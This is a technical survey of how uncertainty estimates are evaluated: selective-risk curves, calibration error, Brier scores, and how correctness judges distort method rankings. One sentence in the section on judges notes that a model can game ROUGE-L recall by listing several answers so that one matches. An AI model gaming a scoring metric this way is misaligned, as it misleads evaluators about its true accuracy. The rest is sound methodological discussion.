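*DeepGamblers* trains a classifier with an extra option to abstain and uses that option's output as its uncertainty score. On CIFAR-10, it was more accurate than MC dropout with entropy and ordered its predictions better, but had a worse AURC. Only a few of its 446 errors caused this. Four of them were among its most confident 27% of predictions, and each produced a visible jump in selective risk. Ranking the methods by AUGRC instead of AURC moved DeepGamblers from eighth place to third and MC dropout with entropy from fifth to seventh.

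Traub and colleagues then looked at the images behind the most confident errors of both methods and found that they were highly ambiguous or mislabelled. An accurate model will often be confident and right about a mislabelled image, but the test will count its prediction as a confident error. AURC gives these errors the greatest weight, so a few labelling mistakes can decide which method scores better. In AUGRC, the most confident error counts only about twice as much as an average error.

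### When confident errors deserve more weight

Confident errors arguably should count heavily when mistakes are dangerous. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, studied software that detects malicious Android apps. They chose e-AURC over AUGRC as their main measure of ranking because e-AURC stresses errors that stay accepted however strict the cut-off becomes. The two measures ordered their methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

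e-AURC is an awkward fit for Herzog and colleagues' own application, which sends the 400 most uncertain apps each month to analysts, on average about 12% of arrivals, and accepts the detector's classification of the rest. At 88% coverage, an error on the app ranked most certain and an error on one in the middle of the ranking are both accepted and can do the same harm, but e-AURC weights the first far more heavily. Herzog and colleagues also report the share of errors among the 400 most uncertain apps, which is closer to what an analyst needs to know.

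The case for AURC is stronger for users who would accept only the safest predictions. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong prediction treated as certain, score C earned far more points than the original score. C also ranks first by AURC, but the original score ranks first by AUGRC (0.0616 against 0.0640, where lower is better). AURC is therefore the better guide for a hospital with this penalty, even though C has a worse AUROC.

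A short calculation shows why AUGRC misses this. With a penalty of c points, the average score per prediction is

coverage − (1 + c) × generalized risk.

Averaged over all levels of coverage, this becomes ½ − (1 + c) × AUGRC. Ranking methods by AUGRC therefore gives the same order as ranking them by this average, whatever the penalty, but the average only represents someone equally likely to choose any coverage. A person who faces a high penalty would choose a low coverage, and AUGRC also counts cut-offs that this person would never use.

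Whether AURC's behaviour is a flaw depends partly on the standard used. Traub and colleagues build AUROC into their requirements and fault AURC for disagreeing with it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) instead faults AUROC because it doesn't always agree with the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is one minus AURC. Mathematics can't settle the disagreement because the two measures suit different users.

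Still, AURC is a crude way to express caution, because its weights come from dividing by the number of predictions kept rather than from any estimate of harm, and users cannot adjust them. A better option is the *partial AUGRC* that Traub and colleagues suggest, which restricts the area to the coverages an application allows. Up to 50% coverage, it is 0.003 for C and 0.011 for the original score, so C comes first here too. A hospital that knows its penalty has an even more direct option, which is to compare points at a cut-off chosen on separate data. Both options can emphasise confident predictions where the application requires it, but the labels of the most confident errors still need checking.

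### Errors with different costs

The standard forms of AURC and AUGRC treat every error as equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two systems have the same AURC if their answers, ranked from most to least confident, follow the same sequence of right and wrong. For example, one system could make its most confident error on an algebra exercise and a less confident one on a drug dose, while the other did the opposite, and their AURC and e-AURC would still be identical. The proof extends to any measure computed only from that sequence, which includes AUGRC when answers are scored only as right or wrong. AUGRC can avoid this problem by adding up the harm from accepted errors instead of counting them, because it meets Traub and colleagues' requirement that a measure should work with any kind of error.

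Lei and colleagues propose a measure called *UtilityAUC*. A correct answer earns 1 point, as does declining a question that has no proper answer. A wrong answer loses an amount specific to the question, and declining an answerable question loses 2 points. UtilityAUC is the average score over all levels of coverage, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To set the penalties for wrong answers on 15,000 questions, language models compared four questions at a time and picked those on which failure would matter most and least. On a sample that people also rated, the models' and people's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71, which is reasonable agreement. However, the penalties are still estimates made without knowing who is asking or why.

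Of the 20 language models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most answerable questions correctly, 75%, but its UtilityAUC was 0.730. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.823. Half the test questions had no proper answer, and Gemini 3.6 Flash declined 92% of these, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lei and colleagues recorded only whether each model answered or declined, so all answers were tied in confidence, as were all refusals. The main results therefore reflect how readily the models decline and how much their mistakes lower the score, not whether they are more confident when they are right.

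## Calibration, and why it does not show whether uncertainty separates right from wrong

AUROC, AURC and AUGRC depend only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score would leave them unchanged. But a person who reads "85% confident" next to an answer will take the number literally. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches the share of predictions at that confidence that are correct. The statistician A. P. Dawid stated this requirement for weather forecasts in 1982, as described in OpenAI's paper on hallucination. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

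### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, usually ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that are correct. The ECE is the average size of these gaps, in which each bin counts in proportion to its number of predictions:

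ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the three groups of the running example have confidence 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. With ten bins, each group has a bin to itself.

| Confidence | Predictions | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 66 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.027 |
| 0.85 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.033 |
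| 0.75 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.10. This equals the average confidence (0.90) minus the accuracy (0.80), because confidence is higher than accuracy in every bin.

The number of bins can change the ECE a great deal, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. Suppose the model instead gave the 66 safest predictions a confidence of 0.75 and the other 34 a confidence of 0.90. These scores are badly wrong and give the riskier predictions higher confidence. The ECE is 0.21 with ten bins, but it falls to 0.001 with two, one for each half of the scale, because all 100 predictions then share a bin.

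### A calibrated model that cannot flag an error

Even with perfect bins, a low ECE does not mean the confidence is informative. Galil and colleagues show this with two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same.

| Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1 |

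A model that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't identify the 5% that are wrong. A second model, whose predictions are always right at confidence 0.6 and always wrong at 0.4, is badly calibrated, but an investor who acts only on its predictions at 0.6 avoids every wrong one.

Which model is better depends on how heavily mistakes count. In 100 predictions, the second model scores 40 points whatever the penalty for a mistake, while the first scores 95 minus 5 times the penalty. The first model is ahead as long as the penalty for a mistake is smaller than the reward for 11 correct predictions. Galil and colleagues conclude that the right measure also depends on the use. They give the example of a weather forecaster, who must make a forecast every day and so needs accurate probabilities, not the option of withholding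 doubtful forecasts.

Any model can reach an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as the confidence of every prediction. OpenAI uses two more extreme examples to argue that the calibration error reported for the test Humanity's Last Exam should not be treated as a measure of hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%, though it never hallucinates. AUROC can't be computed in either case, because it compares correct predictions with wrong ones and each model makes only one kind.

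### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* measures calibration and separation together. It counts a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared difference between this outcome and the confidence:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. A correct prediction with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, and a wrong one adds 0.81.

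If predictions with equal confidence form a group, the score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base-rate term

- The **calibration term** is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its share of correct predictions. It resembles the ECE but squares the gaps, and it is 0 for perfect calibration.
- The **resolution** is the average squared gap between a group's share of correct predictions and the overall accuracy. It is high when the method puts right and wrong predictions into different groups.
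- The **base-rate term** is a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. The uncertainty method has no influence on it unless it changes the predictions.

| Confidence | Calibration term | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, always 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Running example, true group accuracies (0.91, 0.67, 0.50) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.135 |
| Running example, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
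| Galil and colleagues' 95% model | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Galil and colleagues' 40% model | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.160 |

The first two rows both have an ECE of zero, and the 0.025 improvement in Brier score between them comes from better separation of correct and wrong predictions. The third row has the same groups, but its confidence is too high, which removes about two thirds of that improvement.

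(Galil and colleagues use a version of the score that adds up the squared errors for all three possible labels. It gives their two models 0.096 and 0.54, in the same order as here.)

### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a prediction has a chance p of being correct and the model gives it confidence q. The expected score is

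p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. If p is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a confidence of 0.7, 0.25 for a confidence of 0.9, and 0.30 for a confidence of 1.

The Brier score has to square the difference between confidence and outcome. Without squaring, a method that is right 70% of the time would get a better expected score by exaggerating its confidence to 1 than by reporting 0.7 (0.30 against 0.42, where lower is better). The *log score*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong prediction with confidence 0.99 scores 4.6, twice as much as one with confidence 0.9, whereas the Brier score for a single prediction can't exceed 1.

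The ECE is not a proper scoring rule in this sense. A model that could distinguish the three groups in the running example would not get a worse ECE by always giving 0.80.

### Comparing models by Brier score

When methods score the same predictions, the base-rate term is the same for all of them, and only calibration and resolution can differ. When the models differ, accuracy also affects the score. Galil and colleagues' 95% model has a better Brier score than any version of the running example, although its confidence does not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Low accuracy can also improve the score. A model that is right 20% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.20 scores 0.160, the same as a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives 0.80, because the confidence predicts correctness equally well in both cases.

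ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, ranked 15 language models by Brier score. Each model answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times, with a probability from 0 to 100 for each answer, and a human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for first place at 0.103. The table compares some of the published scores with what each model would have scored by always stating its own overall accuracy, which is the base-rate term.

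| | Accuracy | Always stating its accuracy | Actual Brier score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.182 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.143 | 0.103 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.208 | 0.105 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.220 | 0.191 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.247 | 0.367 | −0.120 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 have tied scores, but more of Gemini's score comes from accuracy, while Claude's confidence adds about twice as much to its score as Gemini's does. The volunteer's confidence adds the most, though this was only one person.

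The same calculation casts doubt on the benchmark's baseline. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875 on questions with four options. The guesser gets this respectable score despite being right only a quarter of the time, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, yet its confidence is clearly informative. By contrast, replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence with a constant would have improved its score a lot.

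*Confidence Bench* reports no AUROC, and the gain is only a partial substitute because it equals resolution minus the calibration term. Some of the gain may also be easy to achieve. Half the questions ask for things a model is unlikely to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and a model only has to recognise the type of question to lower its confidence.

The study's ECE figures also depend on how ECE is calculated. With ten bins, Claude Opus 4.6 is slightly better calibrated than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.069 against 0.086). The gap is much wider (0.059 against 0.115) when the calculation smooths over nearby confidence values instead of using bins.

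### When the best-calibrated method is not the best at separating

Good calibration and good separation went together only loosely across Galil and colleagues' 523 image classifiers. The rank correlation between AUROC and ECE was −0.44, so models with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower calibration error. But the correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets and +0.76 among 28 XCiT networks, where models that separated right from wrong better tended to be worse calibrated.

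*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares uncertainty methods more directly. It added 18 methods to the same pretrained ImageNet network and trained each for the same number of passes through the data. Two *evidential* methods, which train a network to output a range of plausible probabilities, had the highest AUROC. Temperature scaling and the *Laplace approximation*, which estimates how far the network's weights could move without fitting the training data much worse, had far better ECE than the ordinary network but no better AUROC.

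The evidential methods' predictions were less accurate, and their lead disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods at similar accuracy. The result for temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation is more convincing. Both use extra validation data to adjust the confidence, which greatly improved calibration but barely changed how well uncertainty separated correct predictions from wrong ones.

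With language models, too, the method with the best ECE often isn't the one with the best AUROC. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on a small Llama model, and the two measures favored different methods in three of four question sets. On school mathematics problems, the probability of the whole answer had the best AUROC (0.838) and an ECE of 0.104. A method that combines this probability with the agreement between ten sampled answers had the best ECE (0.081) but a lower AUROC (0.786).

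These ECE values are partly arbitrary, though. Neither score is a probability of being correct, so Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1 over the test questions. A different rescaling would change the ECE but barely affect the AUROC. A fair comparison of calibration would first use separate data to fit a conversion from each score to a probability.

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) describe a persistent trade-off between calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. They collected 347,496 answers from six models that reason step by step, and trained small separate networks to predict whether each answer was correct.

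| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text of the reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 | 0.217 |
| The same, with a layer for its step-by-step structure | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.211 |
| Best Brier score: links between reasoning steps | 0.656 | 0.175 | 0.208 |
| Model states its own confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 0.307 |

Different methods have the best AUROC and the best ECE, but the method with the best ECE is only 0.002 behind on AUROC, far less than the variation between the six models. This is weak evidence for a trade-off. The researchers' early experiments are better evidence that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good calibration. Choosing settings for AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration, so they switched to a score that gives 60% of the weight to AUROC and 40% to calibration. The method in the third row has a slightly better Brier score than the one in the second,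 despite being worse on both AUROC and ECE, so the Brier score isn't a simple blend of the two.

### Agents that expect to succeed

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of calibration alone improving. The study gave 100 programming tasks to *agents*, language models that work through a task by reading files and running commands. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the probability that it worked. The reviewers were far too optimistic. Those built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, and 22% worked.

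Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This adversarial prompt reduced the calibration error of all three models.

| Model | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, bug-hunting | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

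To find out why, they compared how much the estimates fell on working and on failing code. For GPT the falls were almost identical, 0.11 and 0.12. Lowering all the estimates by a similar amount improves calibration when they are too high, but it doesn't help anyone find the faulty code. *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to turn scores into probabilities, reduced the ECE of the ordinary reviews to 0.01 without any bug-hunting. So for GPT, the extra review, which cost more than twice as much per task, achieved less than Platt scaling.

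The other two models lowered their estimates more on failing code than on passing code. Gemini's fell by 0.18 on failing code and 0.05 on passing code, and Claude's by 0.16 and 0.08. This would improve separation, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant. Every AUROC in the table is imprecise. For GPT's ordinary reviews, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

Two other results from the same study fit this pattern. When agents estimated their chances of success during the work, GPT's average estimate fell from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% at three quarters. Its ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53. When estimates from before and after the work were combined, taking the higher one gave GPT and Claude their best AUROC (0.68 and 0.65) but their worst ECE (0.44 and 0.46), so choosing by ECE would have ruled out that combination.

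### When calibration matters, and how to repair it

Calibration matters most to someone who weighs the possible gain and loss in a single case. Suppose each correct prediction earns 1 point and each mistake loses 3, so that the break-even confidence is 75%. With the confidence values 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, a user of the running example would accept the first two groups and earn 36 points. Accepting the first group alone would earn 42, because the second group is right only 67% of the time. The predictions were ordered well enough to allow the better decision, but the user made the worse one because 0.85 was too high for the second group.

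A user with many similar cases can avoid this by choosing a cut-off on past cases with known outcomes, whatever the scale of the scores. That is harder when the harm from an error varies from case to case. A doctor may accept a 70% chance of being right before a harmless treatment but require 98% before surgery, so a single cut-off won't work for both. Calibration alone isn't enough for the doctor either. A model that gives 0.80 for every patient is calibrated if it is right for 80% of them, but its scores don't show which patients belong to the group with a 50% chance of error.

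Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor separation of right from wrong predictions. Given some cases with known outcomes, one can replace 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 with 0.91, 0.67 and 0.50, which improves the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.135. Any conversion that turns higher scores into higher probabilities keeps the predictions in the same order, so AUROC, AURC and AUGRC stay the same. For the 40% model that predicts share prices, the same fix would turn 0.6 into 1 and 0.4 into 0, giving it a perfect Brier score. No such conversion can help the 95% model, because equal scores always convert to the same probability.

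Among common calibration methods, isotonic regression can create ties by giving neighbouring scores the same value, and temperature scaling can change the order of the scores. Temperature scaling also sometimes raises the ECE, as Galil and colleagues found, because its constant is chosen to optimise the log score rather than the calibration error.

A correction to calibration also depends on new cases resembling the ones used to fit it. Mucsányi and colleagues measured calibration again after slightly corrupting the test images. On ImageNet, the ECE hardly changed, and for some methods it improved. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network and one kind of ensemble became much worse calibrated, so good calibration on the original test images did not guarantee good calibration on slightly different ones.

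## Who decides which predictions are correct

All the measures described so far require each prediction to be labeled correct or wrong. For an image classifier, a program can do this by comparing the predicted label with the reference label. Free-text answers are harder to check because "Paris", "It's in Paris" and "the French capital" are all right answers to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" A *correctness judge* is the person, text-matching rule or language model that labels each answer correct or wrong. A judge's mistakes can change the ranking of uncertainty methods even when the answers and uncertainty scores stay the same.

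### Kinds of judge

People are the most trusted judges. They read the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. The simplest automatic method is *exact match*, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters.

*Word overlap* is more lenient. ROUGE-L, a common version, finds the longest series of words that the reference and the answer both contain in the same order. It divides the length of that series by the length of the reference (recall) and by the length of the answer (precision), then takes the harmonic mean of the two, called F1. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", recall is 1, precision is 1/6 and F1 is 0.29. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject this correct answer and a cut-off of 0.1 would accept it.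 *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) reports that published tests of uncertainty methods have used both cut-offs. ROUGE-L can also accept a wrong answer when the reference is a full sentence. "The capital of France is Lyon" shares five of its six words with the right answer and scores 0.83.

*Meaning similarity* uses a small language model to turn both texts into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. It also needs a cut-off. A *language-model judge* receives the question, the reference and the answer, and outputs yes or no.

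BLEU, another overlap measure, can fail simply because an answer is short. It compares runs of up to four words, and Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that the standard software returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in the tests they examined have one or two.

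### How often researchers check the judge

For *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, for papers published from 2020 to March 2026. They found 67 that tested uncertainty methods on generated text. Some of these papers used more than one judge to decide which predictions were correct.

| Judge | Papers |
|---|---|
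| Language model | 26 |
| Word overlap | 19 |
| Exact or near-exact match | 14 |
| Meaning similarity | 11 |
| Not identifiable | 7 |
| People | 6 |

Ilia and Aziz count 61 of the papers (91%) as using an automated judge, and only 14 of those (23%) checked it against people. For seven of the 61, they could not identify the judge, and nobody can repeat a test without knowing how its predictions were judged.

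### An experiment with good and poor judges

Ilia and Aziz then tested how much the judge matters. They gave 300 questions, 100 of them deliberately ambiguous, to four small language models from the Llama and Qwen families. A person labelled all 1,200 answers. Seven uncertainty methods scored the same answers:

- the probability of the answer
- the same probability adjusted for length
- the entropy of ten sampled answers
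- the entropy after grouping samples with the same meaning
- the share of samples that do not contradict the answer
- the probability the model gives to its answer being true
- the confidence the model states in words

For each model and set of 100 questions, the researchers ranked the methods by AUROC, first using human labels and then using labels from many automated judges. They grouped the judges by F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. Good judges scored above 0.7, medium ones between 0.3 and 0.7, and poor ones below 0.3. The table averages the published results over the 12 combinations of model and question set (11 for medium judges). "Best" and "worst" refer to the ranking by human labels.

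| Judges | Average place of the best method | Average place of the worst method | Change in AUROC, best method | Change in AUROC, worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.7 | 6.2 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 3.1 | 4.9 | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Poor | 4.4 | 4.1 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

With poor judges, the best method finished slightly behind the worst one on average. Its average place was below fourth in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the best method used the answer's probability, with or without the length adjustment, and poor judges raised its AUROC. On trivia questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, poor judges moved the entropy of sampled answers from last place to nearly first and raised its AUROC from 0.67 to an average of 0.96.

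Some of this change in rank would occur with any second set of labels, because a method that ranks first of seven on only 100 answers usually does so partly by luck. But when a second person relabelled two of the 12 combinations, the AUROC values and ranks followed similar patterns, so luck is probably not the main reason.

A judge that agrees well with people can still produce a poor ranking of the uncertainty methods. Among judges with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking much better than others. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking a judge by comparing its rankings with those from human labels, and repeating the check for new tasks, models or uncertainty methods.

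### Why the best methods lose most

Ilia and Aziz illustrate the problem with six answers and two uncertainty methods, one perfect and one poor. The table gives one set of labels that fits their totals.

| Answer | Truth | Judge's label | Perfect method | Poor method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Certain | Certain |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Certain | Uncertain |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Certain | Certain |
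| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Uncertain | Certain |
| 5 | Wrong | Correct | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 6 | Wrong | Correct | Uncertain | Certain |

The perfect method makes no mistakes by the true labels, and the poor one makes three, on answers 2, 4 and 6. By the judge's labels, the perfect method makes three mistakes and the poor one makes four, so the gap between them shrinks from three mistakes to one. Each wrong label turns a success into a mistake or a mistake into a success. The perfect method has only successes, so all three wrong labels count against it. The poor method loses credit on answers 3 and 5 but gains it on answer 6, where it was certain about a wrong answer that the judge accepted.

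### Random mistakes

The same thing happens to AUROC when a judge's mistakes are random. If half the answers are correct and the judge mislabels a share p of them at random, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

When 10% of the labels are wrong, a method with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.82, and one with a true AUROC of 0.60 scores 0.58. An uninformative method stays at 0.50.

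The loss is larger when most answers are correct. Santilli and colleagues derive a more general formula, which simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (s + w − 1),

where s is the share of accepted answers that are really correct and w the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. In the running example, a judge that mislabels 10% of both kinds would accept 72 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, and reject 18 wrong answers and 8 correct ones. So s is 0.97, w is only 0.69, and the AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.66. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers it would have been 0.69.

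Random mistakes shrink every method's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't change the ranking in a large test as long as s + w is above 1. They also narrow the gaps between methods, so chance can more easily reverse the order in a small test.

### When the judge and the method share a bias

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can favour one method over another. Suppose a judge in the running example correctly marks all 20 wrong answers as wrong, but also marks eight of the 80 correct answers as wrong. It labels 92 of the 100 answers correctly whichever eight it rejects, but the measured AUROC depends on which eight they are.

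| Correct answers that the judge rejects | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Eight at random | 0.67 |
| Eight from the most certain group | 0.62 |
| All eight in the most uncertain group | 0.86 |

In the last row, the method gets credit for being uncertain about eight correct answers. This happens when some feature of an answer both raises its uncertainty score and makes the judge likely to reject it.

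Answer length is such a feature. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each successive piece of text. Each of these is below 1, so longer answers tend to have lower probability and so higher uncertainty. ROUGE-L's F1 score also falls as an answer gets longer, as the Paris example shows. A long correct answer can therefore get both a high uncertainty score and a "wrong" label, so the uncertainty method seems to have detected an error even though the answer was correct.

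Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight uncertainty methods, seven judges, four models and four sets of questions. They also included answer length as an uncertainty method. Length was competitive with the real methods when the judge used word overlap or meaning similarity, but came last when the judge was a language model. The effect was probably stronger because the models were instructed to answer in a brief but complete sentence, while the reference answers in such tests are often just a name or a date.

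To find out which judges to trust, the researchers had four people label each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed with them best. ROUGE-L recall, which ignores answer length, came next, though a model can exploit it by listing several answers, one of which may match. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the same pattern for methods that detect made-up answers. All of them did much worse under a language-model judge that had been checked against people, and answer length could work as well as complex detectors.

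Using a language model as the judge removes most of the length bias but may introduce other biases. If the same model judges the answers and supplies the uncertainty scores, it may give low uncertainty to the same wrong answers it marks as correct. Unusual words in an answer can also raise a model's uncertainty and reduce word overlap with the reference. Santilli and colleagues advise checking any language-model judge against human judgments before using it on a new task.

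### Choosing a judge to favour a method

Researchers can influence which uncertainty method looks best by choosing the judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed this by searching for the judge and settings that most favoured each of 14 methods and comparing the results with the average across several language-model judges. The table shows how often some of the methods ranked in the top three.

| Uncertainty method | Average of language-model judges | Most favourable judge |
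|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely piece of the answer | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity (average improbability of the answer's pieces) | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0% | 19% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods gained. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this on purpose, but a researcher who tries several cut-offs and reports the one that seems to work best would get much the same result without meaning to.

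Their main remedy is to use several language-model judges with different models and instructions, compute AUROC separately for each judge, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The judging for all their experiments cost about $40, so cost is little reason to use only one judge. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, and language models trained on similar text may share many.

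A second remedy is to use tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code that must pass tests or text that must meet stated constraints. On the constrained-text task, language-model judges did poorly at reproducing the ranking of uncertainty methods obtained from exact checks. Only the largest judges came close, after the researchers changed the instructions. But the best methods differed between tasks, so a reliable ranking on code may not hold for factual questions.

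### Judges of clinical predictions

Medical predictions show that a language model isn't always the best judge. Zhu, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision–Language Models*, collected 23,254 predictions by three models on three tasks, such as predicting which conditions a patient would have on leaving intensive care. They kept the predictions and uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the judge. One judge was exact match, one was BEM, a small model trained to recognise matching answers, and the third was a language model. On the intensive-care task, the AUROC values were:

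| Uncertainty method | Exact match | BEM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 0.618 | 0.518 | 0.606 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.616 | 0.522 | 0.604 |
| LogTokU | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.543 | 0.512 | 0.525 |

LogTokU, which uses the model's raw outputs for each piece of text, ranges from 0.440 to 0.586 depending on the judge. It does better than Self-Certainty with the language model as judge and worse with BEM. The choice of judge matters less for first place. On the other two tasks, the same method comes first under all three judges, and on this one, first place only changes between two forms of entropy that are almost tied.

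Two reviewers also labelled 450 of the predictions by hand.

| Judge | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 4 of 229 | 0 of 221 |
| BEM | 0 of 229 | 9 of 221 |
| Language model | 0 of 229 | 16 of 221 |

Exact match did best because the models had to choose from short lists of diagnoses or outcomes, which left little room for rephrasing. All 16 of the language model judge's mistakes were among the 30 answers that the reviewers called invalid or uncertain. Such mistakes are a problem when testing uncertainty methods, because a method that rightly flags a hedged answer loses credit if the judge accepts the answer.

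BEM's result is harder to explain because it changed AUROC by only 0.017 on average in the hand-labelled sample, but for LogTokU on the full intensive-care data, the AUROCs under BEM and exact match differed by 0.142. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues built the sample so that exact match accepted half of it. If far more than half of the predictions in the full data were wrong, the few per cent that BEM accepts by mistake could make up a large part of its "correct" group. The researchers have no human labels for the full data, so they can't tell which AUROC is closest to the truth.

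### How reliable human labels are

People also disagree about which answers are correct. The usual measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. For the two sets of answers that both annotators labelled, Ilia and Aziz report a kappa of 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones. If about half the answers were correct, the annotators would have disagreed on about 6% of the trivia answers and 12% or 13% of the ambiguous ones. In the clinical study, where answers came from fixed lists, the reviewers initially disagreed on only 5 of 450 (a kappa of 0.978).

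Agreement between annotators doesn't prove that they are right. Ilia and Aziz were the two annotators in their own experiment, and they followed the same guidelines. One guideline was to accept an answer that contained the right name without checking its other claims. Two people who follow this rule will agree that such an answer is correct even if those claims are false.

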